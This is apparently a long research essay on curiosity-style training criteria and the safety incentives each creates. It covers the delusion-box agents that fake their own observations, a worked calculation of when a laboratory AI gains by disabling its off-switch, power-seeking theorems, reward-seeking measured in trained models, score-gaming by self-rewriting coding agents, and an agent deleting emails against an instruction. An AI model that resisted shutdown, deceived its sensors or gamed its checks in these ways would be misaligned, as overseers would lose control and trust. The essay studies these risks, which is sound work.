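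Compression progress is the criterion most directly connected to factorization, because storing a repeated pattern once saves bits. The best evidence comes from DreamCoder, which compresses solutions to tasks that people chose. It is an open question whether a system that also chose its tasks by compression progress would build equally useful parts.

Picbreeder's visitors judged pictures without seeing the networks behind them, so the tidy networks were a by-product of their choices. An interestingness model that evaluated code or proofs could reward clear explanations directly, but it would need some way to check them.

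An agent that seeks empowerment benefits from a tool that works, whether or not anyone understands it. The agent has some reason to build reusable tools, because they give it more options, but no reason to explain them.

In the table, ratings marked E are based mainly on experiment, and those marked A mainly on argument. The last row gives a fixed score for comparison.

| Criterion | Does the work refine the objective? | Does it separate and reuse parts? | Does an accurate explanation come with the result? | Do candidates come from understanding? |
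|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Partly: topics change, the formula stays fixed (E) | No direct pressure (A) | No (A) | Mostly trial (E) |
| Compression progress | Partly: topics can change, the formula stays fixed (A) | Yes, when solutions share structure (E) | Partly: definitions, but no reliable account of their meaning (E) | Mixed: trial, guided by earlier solutions (E) |
| Interestingness, judged by people | Yes: Picbreeder's visitors changed their aims (E) | Yes, in three small networks (E) | No: researchers had to look inside (E) | Trial, with people selecting (E) |
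| Interestingness, judged by a model | Partly: tasks change, often repetitively (E) | Unknown | Only if the model can check it (A) | Mostly trial (E) |
| Empowerment | No (A) | Only where reuse adds options (A) | No (A) | Depends on how the agent plans (A) |
| Fixed score, as in AlphaEvolve | No: people revise it (E) | Not required (A) | No: readable code, unchecked comments (A) | Mixed: informed proposals, mass testing (E) |

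## What each criterion gives a planning system reason to seek

People can study an unexplained artifact for as long as they like if the system that made it doesn't interfere. A system that plans ahead may have reasons to interfere, and these depend on what its criterion counts. The most detailed analysis compares agents with four different goals, each given a device for faking its own observations.

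### Four agents and a delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes four variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but it makes the comparison cleaner because the agents plan perfectly, so any bad behavior must come from their utility functions.

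| Agent | Utility at each step | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observation, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, otherwise 0 | All, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
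| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the step that is $m$ steps away |

In the last row, $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the environments that still fit $h$. Each observation that rules out some environments lowers $\rho(h)$, so the agent's utility rises as it learns.

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent chooses the program that the box uses to turn the real observation into the one the agent receives. In the chemistry laboratory, the box could be software that edits the instruments' readings before they reach the system.

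The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever, once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, written $P(DB)$ in the paper, and let $r$ be its average reward without the box. Ring and Orseau make the assumptions least favorable to the box. If the box doesn't exist, trying to use it earns nothing, while ignoring it earns the maximum reward. The two options are then worth

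$$\text{use the box: } P, \qquad \text{ignore it: } P\,r+(1-P),$$

and the first is larger when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r=0.5$, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds about 0.67. With $r=0.9$, $P$ must exceed about 0.91, because the agent has more to lose. These thresholds are upper limits. If ignoring the box earned the same average $r$ whether or not the box existed, the threshold would be $r$, or 0.5 in the first case.

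The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it can satisfy its goal by faking them. Suppose this takes three faked observations, while reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so using the box to fake the observations is worth trying once the probability that it works exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%.

The prediction-seeking agent chooses to stop observing the world, because its complicated surroundings will keep causing prediction errors, whereas it can predict a constant signal perfectly. It also makes fewer errors learning that the box exists than learning how the rest of the world works. Once it thinks the box probably exists, it programs the box to replace all its observations with a predictable signal.

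The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box, because it wrote the box's program and learns nothing from the output except that the box works. It has to observe the real world to rule out more environments. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently, and that it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended.

The paper presents its results as "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs, although it includes proofs where possible. For example, the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its true environment, and the learning version is only expected to behave similarly.

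### Agents that can lose their own code

So far nothing could harm the agents. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite each agent's code. They also added a fifth agent whose only aim is to keep its original code.

They examined a simple case in which the environment can replace an agent only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to show zero reward. The reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step while its code is intact, but gets nothing once its code is replaced. Its utility is therefore 1 exactly when its code has survived. The survival agent has the same utility, so the best behavior is the same for both, regardless of where the reward originally came from. The reward-seeking agent can also fake its reward while leaving its other observations unedited, which lets it keep watching for threats.

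The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it needs to see the world to notice threats, but looking causes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent could find somewhere safe before using the box. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to become safe.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it wouldn't choose informative actions if a change to the code made it a simpleton. But survival isn't enough, because an agent that stays in a vault learns nothing new. It has to keep exploring and accept some risk. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous".

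This result is reassuring about self-deception, because an agent that is truly interested in the world has a reason to keep its instruments accurate. But the same interest also gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, so the result is much less reassuring about shutdown.

### Noise, traps and running out of things to learn

Orseau (2011) introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. Orseau wanted a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher to define its rewards. The agent works well in a world without randomness, where every surprise rules out some hypothesis about the world. In a random world it has the noisy TV problem, because each frame of static makes the agent's history less probable and so raises its utility.

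Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding information gain instead. They showed that the agent doesn't count noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes. It also avoids inescapable traps. By the same reasoning, it would have reason to avoid permanent shutdown, after which it could learn nothing more.

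With *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter released AIXIjs, software that runs approximate versions of these agents in small grid worlds. In one demonstration, a tile near a corner produces random observations. The agents that seek improbable observations get stuck watching it, while the one that seeks information gain ignores it and explores the maze.

Another of their experiments tested what agents do once they have nothing left to learn. The agents knew the layout of a 10×10 maze and only had to find a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 3/4. Once they had found it, the agents that sought improbable observations stayed there, because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The agent that sought information gain had no preference among its remaining options and moved at random. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-gain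 agent ignored the dispenser's rewards and in one run had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440.

An agent that wanders at random has no reason left to resist shutdown. There is also a limit to how much such an agent can learn. If it begins with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits, however long it runs. But a laboratory system with all of chemistry to study wouldn't come near its limit for a very long time.

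### Learning progress and compression progress

Ring and Orseau's reasoning extends to learning progress and compression progress, though they didn't analyze either. Under either criterion, an agent with unlimited computing power would have little use for the box. The agent knows the program it gave the box, so it can predict the output perfectly and has no error left to reduce. It can also store the output as that short program, which leaves nothing more to compress.

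Real systems are more vulnerable, because the part that plans is often separate from the part that learns. The planner could program the box to show the learner a new pattern every morning that is easy enough to master by evening. The learner's error would fall every day, even though the system learned nothing about chemistry. If the criterion is compression progress, the planner could have the box encrypt a string of ones with a key taken from sensor noise and reveal the key afterwards. This is Yudkowsky's objection carried out inside the system's own sensors.

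Both criteria therefore guard against the blank screen that attracts a prediction-seeking agent, but not against an endless supply of invented puzzles. A system that used the box to supply such puzzles would also have to protect the box, so it could develop the same interest in survival as the reward-seeking agent.

An interestingness model is closer to an ordinary reward. Its score depends on the model's input, so a planner optimizing for high scores could feed it fictional reports of fascinating discoveries.

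### How strong the reason to survive is

Suppose the laboratory system is studying one reaction and expects to learn 8 bits in the first week, then half as much each week as the week before. Its supervisors will switch it off after two weeks. It could prevent this by spending the first week disabling the switch, but it would learn nothing that week and start on the reaction a week late.

If the system accepts the shutdown, it learns 8 + 4 = 12 bits. If it blocks the shutdown and looks four weeks ahead, it learns 0 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 bits. The table shows how many bits it would gain or lose by blocking the shutdown, for different planning horizons. The last column is for a system that finds a new reaction every week and learns 8 bits from each.

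| Horizon | One reaction | A new reaction every week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −8 | −8 |
| 2 weeks | −4 | −8 |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| 4 weeks | +2 | +8 |
| 10 weeks | +4.0 | +56 |
| 52 weeks | +4.0 | +392 |

A system that looks only one or two weeks ahead gains more from continuing to work than from blocking the shutdown. With a longer horizon, it gains more from blocking the shutdown. The gain from a single reaction is at most 4 bits, but with a steady supply of new reactions the gain keeps growing with the horizon. An open-ended system is supposed to have that steady supply, which makes it useful but also gives it a stronger reason to avoid being shut down.

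The incentive to block the shutdown weakens as the system runs out of things to learn, but it doesn't reverse. If the system had already studied the reaction for six weeks, every number in the middle column would be 64 times smaller. The system would still gain up to 0.06 bits by blocking the shutdown, so it would do so if nothing else mattered.

A penalty for running time can completely remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose the criterion subtracts 1 bit for every week of laboratory time, and a switched-off system scores zero. Accepting the shutdown is then worth 7 + 3 = 10 bits. Blocking it is also worth at most −1 + 7 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits, because after that the reaction yields no more each week than the penalty subtracts. With a new reaction every week, however, the same penalty would make little difference.

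The cost works because it lets the signal fall below the value the system gives to shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes this comparison formally. It defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and proves that, for an agent that maximizes its total reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever. If its rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than zero, an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that means certain death. If its rewards are always negative, it will choose such an action.

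Shifting an agent's reward scale from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can make it seek death instead of avoiding it. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences, but here it does because the value of death stays at zero while the other values shift. For example, a predictor that scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a mistake has a reason to keep running. If it instead scores 0 for a correct guess and −1 for a mistake, it ranks its guesses in the same order but would do best to stop.

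Whether Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has reason to survive depends on details that designers could easily miss. Its utility, $-\rho(h)$, is always negative. In their model, an agent that has lost its code still has a history, but $\rho(h)$ stops falling, so the agent has reason to keep its code. If death instead ended the history and counted as zero, death would have higher utility than any amount of knowledge. Changing the utility to $1-\rho(h)$ would reverse that ranking without changing which experiments are informative to the agent.

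The internal criteria differ in the preferences about shutdown they would give a system. Signed learning progress is negative when a system forgets faster than it learns, so a system that expected to get worse would prefer shutdown. MAGELLAN uses the absolute value of learning progress, which is never negative. Compression progress can't be negative either if the system keeps its old model whenever a new one is worse. An interestingness model could use any scale, so the system's preference about shutdown would depend on whether dull work scored zero or below. For an agent that seeks its own empowerment, shutdown is always the worst possible state.

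Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use a negative scale to make an agent end itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk. For example, it might damage the laboratory to force a shutdown.

They also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety each time it survives a danger, because it can never observe its own death. A system that had never been switched off might therefore put little effort into preventing a shutdown. But this is weak protection if the system can read about how its supervisors switched off other systems.

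### What the theorems about power add

These results concern particular goals. A separate group of theorems asks what most goals have in common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

The reward function $R$ gives each state a reward, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over many such functions. $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

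If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, the average reward of its one state. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The paper's claims about "most" goals come from swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states: switched off, in room A, or in room B. The rewards for these states are 0, 1 and 5 in some order. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would choose shutdown in one third of the cases. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, it would do so in one case in 1,001.

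Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and applied it to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues also point out that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent rewarded only for curiosity.

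The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite, fully observable world, and the result about shutdown applies when the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews later work, Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems in 2022 to a broad class of agents that don't act optimally. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent with a learned goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

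In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of this shows that AI systems would disempower humanity. An agent could find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. A theorem that agents tend to avoid shutdown also doesn't show how much power they would seek, or at whose expense.

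In another objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. Since Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, the theorem now implies that most goals favor going there. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. The original argument about shutdown relied on the same kind of counting.

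Thorstad also questions what we can learn about a real agent by swapping rewards. On paper, we can swap the values of someone who values helping an old woman cross the street and hates the idea of robbing her, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have grown up with the opposite values. An agent's training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others.

This last objection is strong against predictions about an unknown goal, but it matters less when designers have written a known criterion into a planner. They don't need to count goals to see that a switched-off system makes no learning progress. Dreamland also affects the criteria differently. A system that seeks information would soon have little to gain from the sheep. One that seeks empowerment would go straight in, because empowerment rewards having more reachable states, the kind of counting that Thorstad finds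 implausible as psychology. The 1,000 states within one step give about 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.7 bits for the open floor.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that allows everything another option allows and more. Survival is usually such an option, because an agent that survives can still do nothing. Free information is another, because an agent can always ignore it. Almost any planner therefore has a reason to be curious, usually as a means to other goals, and internal criteria make curiosity a goal in itself.

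Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank them all. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it picks, and the other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%. An agent that only cares about avoiding one outcome will choose the first option, while one that only cares about achieving one outcome will choose the second. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on its goals.

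Tarsney expects that power best predicts an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly complete control, which would help with almost any goal. Power predicts much less in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking it is risky and takes a lot of resources. The laboratory system's reasons to take over a neighboring laboratory therefore depend heavily on whether it could succeed.

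### Whether training on a criterion produces an agent that wants it

These arguments all assume an agent that plans to satisfy its criterion. An agent trained on the criterion might pursue something else. Turner, who led the work on the power theorems, has argued that trained systems generally don't aim at reward. A model can learn actions that earn high reward without representing reward at all.

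Recent experiments suggest that some models do learn to seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, in which an automated grader scores the model's work. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that company leaders prefer honesty. The other said that the grader rewards honesty and that company leaders prefer finishing the task. If a model tries to satisfy the grader, its two copies should behave differently.

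In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and another had learned that it rewards honesty. For an early version of the model, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points. Preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, showed a similar trend on average across 14 evaluations. When the documents instead contrasted users with company leaders, the difference changed comparatively little during training.

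This evidence comes from one family of models. The invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because both mention honesty often. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect something else, such as its future influence.

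Reward can also strengthen habits that it doesn't target. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait $z$ changes in one round of selection by

$$\Delta \bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is how well each attempt does and the bars mark averages. Suppose the laboratory system asks for a new instrument in half of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. The covariance is 0.05 and the average success rate is 0.5, so selecting attempts in proportion to their success raises the share with requests from 50% to 60%, although no one rewarded asking. In the paper's toy model, traits that went with reward rose in the same way, and traits that went against it fell. A trait that no attempt showed couldn't change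 at all. Training on learning progress could likewise strengthen a habit of avoiding interruptions, if that habit went along with progress.

The variety of the training may affect which of these happens. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training makes an agent more likely to reason about how to get reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest this may be because following the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments. A system that keeps inventing new tasks for itself makes its training about as varied as training can be. If the hypothesis holds outside the toy model, open-ended training would tend to produce agents that care about the score itself, the kind most like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent.

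### Whether a curious AI would keep people alive

At the launch of the company xAI in July 2023, Elon Musk proposed making AI safe by making it curious. He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would favor humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

The theory supports part of this. A knowledge-seeking agent would rather observe the real world than a fake one, and people are among the most complicated things in it. An agent with a long horizon would count killing them as a loss, because it would destroy information the agent could never recover, including everything they and their descendants would have invented.

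The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is seldom good for the flies. The criteria raise the same concern, because experiments usually yield more information than observation. Suppose the laboratory system assigns a 50% probability to a new compound being poisonous to people. Giving people the compound could yield a full bit of information about whether it is poisonous, while observing people who never touch it would yield none. The formula for information gain does not account for the harm to the people exposed.

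An interest in people also doesn't require keeping all of them alive. A system estimating what share of people have some trait gains about 9 bits of information from the first million people and only about 6.5 more from the other eight billion. People differ in countless ways, so this example understates how much a system could learn from a whole population. Still, each additional person helps less in answering any general question, and the land and energy they use could support other experiments.

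Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make two objections in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The first is that nobody knows how to give an AI a precise desire, so a company that wanted a curious AI would probably get one that wanted something else. The results on reward-seeking make this objection more concrete. The second is that people aren't the most efficient way to produce truths about the universe, so an AI that cared only about understanding would find better uses for the resources that keep people alive.

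That second objection depends on how powerful the system is. A laboratory system that relies on chemists for supplies and repairs has good reason to treat them well, whatever it is curious about. Musk's argument has to hold for a system that no longer needs anyone. Curiosity gives such a system a reason to keep people available for study, but not to keep them healthy, free or numerous.

### Incentives by criterion

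The table applies to an agent that plans far ahead and really pursues the criterion. For accurate prediction, information gain and external reward, the entries on self-deception and survival draw on the theoretical papers. Most of the other entries extend the same reasoning.

| Criterion | Self-deception | Survival | Resources | Treatment of people | Does the incentive fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
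| Accurate prediction | Yes, by blocking out the world | Yes, if correct guesses score above zero | Whatever keeps the fake signal safe | Possible threats to the signal | No |
| Prediction error | Little need, since noise is enough | Yes | Few beyond a source of noise | Of interest only while unpredictable | Not while there is noise |
| Information gain | No | Yes, while there is more to learn | Instruments and data | Objects of study, including harmful experiments | Yes, as beliefs settle |
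| Learning progress | Possible, with invented puzzles | Yes, while it expects progress | Instruments, computing power and new tasks | Objects of study or sources of tasks | On each task, but not if new ones keep coming |
| Compression progress | Possible, with hidden keys | Yes, while it expects progress | Data, storage and computing power | Objects of study, with their randomness ignored | On ordinary data, but not with new keys |
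| Interestingness model | Yes, if it can choose what the judge reads | Depends on the judge's scale | Access to the judge and material to impress it | Depends on human taste, which includes disasters | Only if the judge marks down repetition |
| Own empowerment | Yes, if measured at the sensors | Always, since shutdown scores lowest | Wanted directly, as added options | Tools, or rivals for control | No |
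| People's empowerment | Possible, if it can alter its own estimate | Yes, as a means | Yes, as a means | More options, perhaps against their wishes | Only if people no longer need its help |
| External reward, for comparison | Yes, once it is sure enough of the box | Yes, if rewards are above zero | Whatever protects the reward signal | Possible threats to the signal | No |

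## Using internal criteria within limits

A designer can limit how much of a system's behavior an internal criterion controls. The chemistry laboratory could use learning progress only as a temporary aid, leave risky experiments to chemists, or keep the system from planning past the end of the day. Because an open-ended system never stops changing, such limits have to keep working as it changes.

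### A safety check that expires

Suppose inspectors approve the laboratory in January, when its system is mixing dilute salts. By October the system is studying compounds that nobody had thought of in January. Sheth and colleagues describe this problem using a threshold. Let $R_s(u)$ be the harm that an observer at time $s$ expects from the artifact that arrives at a later time $u$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most harm that people will accept. A safety check at time $s$ fails to cover the future if

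$$\text{there are times } s<u<v \text{ with}\quad R_s(u)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(v)>\varepsilon.$$

The artifact at time $u$ passes, but a later one exceeds the threshold.

Open-endedness alone doesn't imply this. A system that invented new knitting patterns forever could keep surprising people without harming anyone. The inequalities also describe the easier version of the problem, because both risks are estimates made at time $s$. If inspectors could see in January that October's work would be too risky, they could plan another inspection. But later artifacts are harder for January's observer to predict, so the inspectors may wrongly expect October's compound to be safe.

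A threshold for each artifact doesn't limit the total risk either. If every experiment independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, a system that runs 1,000 experiments has about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Sheth and colleagues see early signs of such drift in OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act in its users' accounts. One user told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the process that condenses it dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks.

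Finding the cause of a failure is also harder in an open-ended system. Engineers often rerun a system with one thing changed and compare the results, but here a small change early on can affect everything that follows, so the two runs may soon have little in common. Recreating the original run is difficult too, because it depended on intermediate results and feedback from its environment that may no longer exist.

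### Creativity and control

Stricter control makes a system easier to predict but may stop it from discovering anything. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The second society will probably make little progress, while the first may also discover and publish better ways to make weapons.

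Breeding and ecology suggest that people can sometimes steer an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, checking each generation before choosing the parents of the next. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, they had no way to recall them, and the toads did great ecological damage without solving the original problem.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to find out how much control is possible. Researchers could run a system for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices to see how far they diverge. They could also ask a system to find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever letting the robot hit a wall. The second test is hard because a system normally learns that a behavior is bad by trying it.

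Sheth and colleagues assert, without deriving it, that safety, speed and novelty form a triangle in which improving any two makes the third worse. This may hold for a system that is already as good as it can be, but a badly designed system could improve on one without getting worse on the others. For example, the laboratory might be both slow and unsafe because it keeps using an outdated test.

### A system that rewrites its own code

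The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how these problems arise in a working system. Its name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore tested each change instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. It then repeats four steps:

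1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few children. An agent that solves 40% of its test tasks and already has four children may be less likely to be chosen than one that solves 30% and has none. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. **Modify.** The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
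3. **Test.** The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. **Store.** If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The fixed benchmark used to judge agents is an external objective. The preference for parents with few children encourages exploration, so the process mixes the two approaches.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old, but the gains still show what the rewriting achieved. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts, then picking the best. They also helped when the researchers used a different language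 model.

Keeping weaker agents was useful. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents. A version of the system that kept only its latest agent made less progress, because one bad change held back everything after it.

The researchers ran all the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and strict time limits. The archive also recorded every change to the code, so people could trace where a feature came from or return to an earlier version. This helps with finding causes, though the record doesn't show why a change worked. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behavior, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automates the writing of research papers, both sometimes gamed the measures or limits their makers set. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach but doesn't remove the incentive to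 game its score.

Several successors leave less of the process fixed or choose changes differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all of its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) introduces a version that can compare how agents from different lines handled the same task before deciding what to change.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also let agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. Over 100 rounds, their system learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers with 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a system designed by people. Its starting score was zero only because the first agent didn't put its answers in the required format. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics were much better than the original agent at producing new agents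 to grade mathematics. They had added memory and a record of which changes worked.

Partly for safety, the researchers kept the tests and, in their main experiments, the method of choosing parents outside the agents' control. They propose letting agents change these parts as future work. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) moves toward this by letting the evaluators evolve too. A new evaluator can take over only after passing a check against known correct answers, and no evaluator controls that check. This protects the system only on questions for which people already have correct answers.

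### When an old score keeps an unsafe program running

Even a fixed and honest test can become unsafe to rely on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. Language models improved small programs that had to check a user's permission before acting. The original program checked every time, but a faster version could store the answer and check again only when the user's local access record changed.

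The researchers then changed the rules so that permission also depended on someone else's approval. When that person withdrew approval, the local record stayed the same, and the faster programs, which had passed every earlier test, kept acting after they had lost permission. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive in each of those runs also contained a correct program.

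Retesting the archived programs under the new rules let the system choose one that passed the updated tests in all 48 runs. However, 6 of the 48 chosen programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events. Retesting corrects outdated scores, but it doesn't reveal dangers that the tests don't cover.

The system also needs a rule for what to do when every candidate fails. In another experiment, it rejected unsafe proposals but kept running the current program, which was also unsafe. Returning to the original program fixed this when the rules hadn't changed. If the rules had changed, the system would have to retest any old program before using it, and pause if none passed.

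These checks didn't eliminate the benefits of self-improvement. In a separate set of experiments, the two strictest procedures ended with fully correct programs that cost, on average, over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which the savings cover only if people use the resulting program often enough. The experiments covered small authorization tasks in which people had written the rules, so they provide little evidence about a laboratory where nobody can list every danger.

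### A curiosity bonus that cancels out

Designers can also limit how long an internal criterion influences behavior. Suppose the laboratory system gets a reward only when it finds a working catalyst. It may never find one by chance, so its designers could add a bonus for promising steps. But the system might then collect the bonus instead of doing the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a simulated bicycle rider that earned a bonus for moving toward a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the bonus on every lap without reaching the goal.

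Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designers give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The system gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back.

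Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the potential is 5 with a prepared sample and 0 without one. The table compares this bonus with a plain bonus of 4.5 for preparing a sample.

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a sample | 4.5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Whole loop, with the second step discounted | 4.5 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |

With the plain bonus, repeating the loop forever is worth $4.5/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 23.7. If finding a catalyst earned 10 and ended the run, the system would earn more by continuing to prepare samples and throw them away. With the potential-based bonus, the loop earns nothing, however often the system repeats it.

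The same cancellation happens on every path. Over $N$ steps, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first term disappears if the run ends in a state with zero potential, or if it continues forever and the potentials stay bounded. That leaves only the potential of the starting state, which the system can't change, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other bonus can make a worse policy look best unless designers know more about the environment.

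Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the bonus helps only temporarily. A learner that receives it makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with different estimates of each action's value. The potential acts as a first guess, which experience gradually corrects.

Curiosity bonuses don't fit the original formula, because they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as on its current state. Forbes and colleagues extended the method to cover them. In one version, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) also describes, the agent receives bonuses throughout an episode, and their total is subtracted from its reward in the last step. If it has received bonuses of 3 and then 2, the last step subtracts 5, apart from an adjustment for discounting. In two small grid worlds, the extended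 methods kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made learning faster. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, so it doesn't cover most empowerment bonuses.

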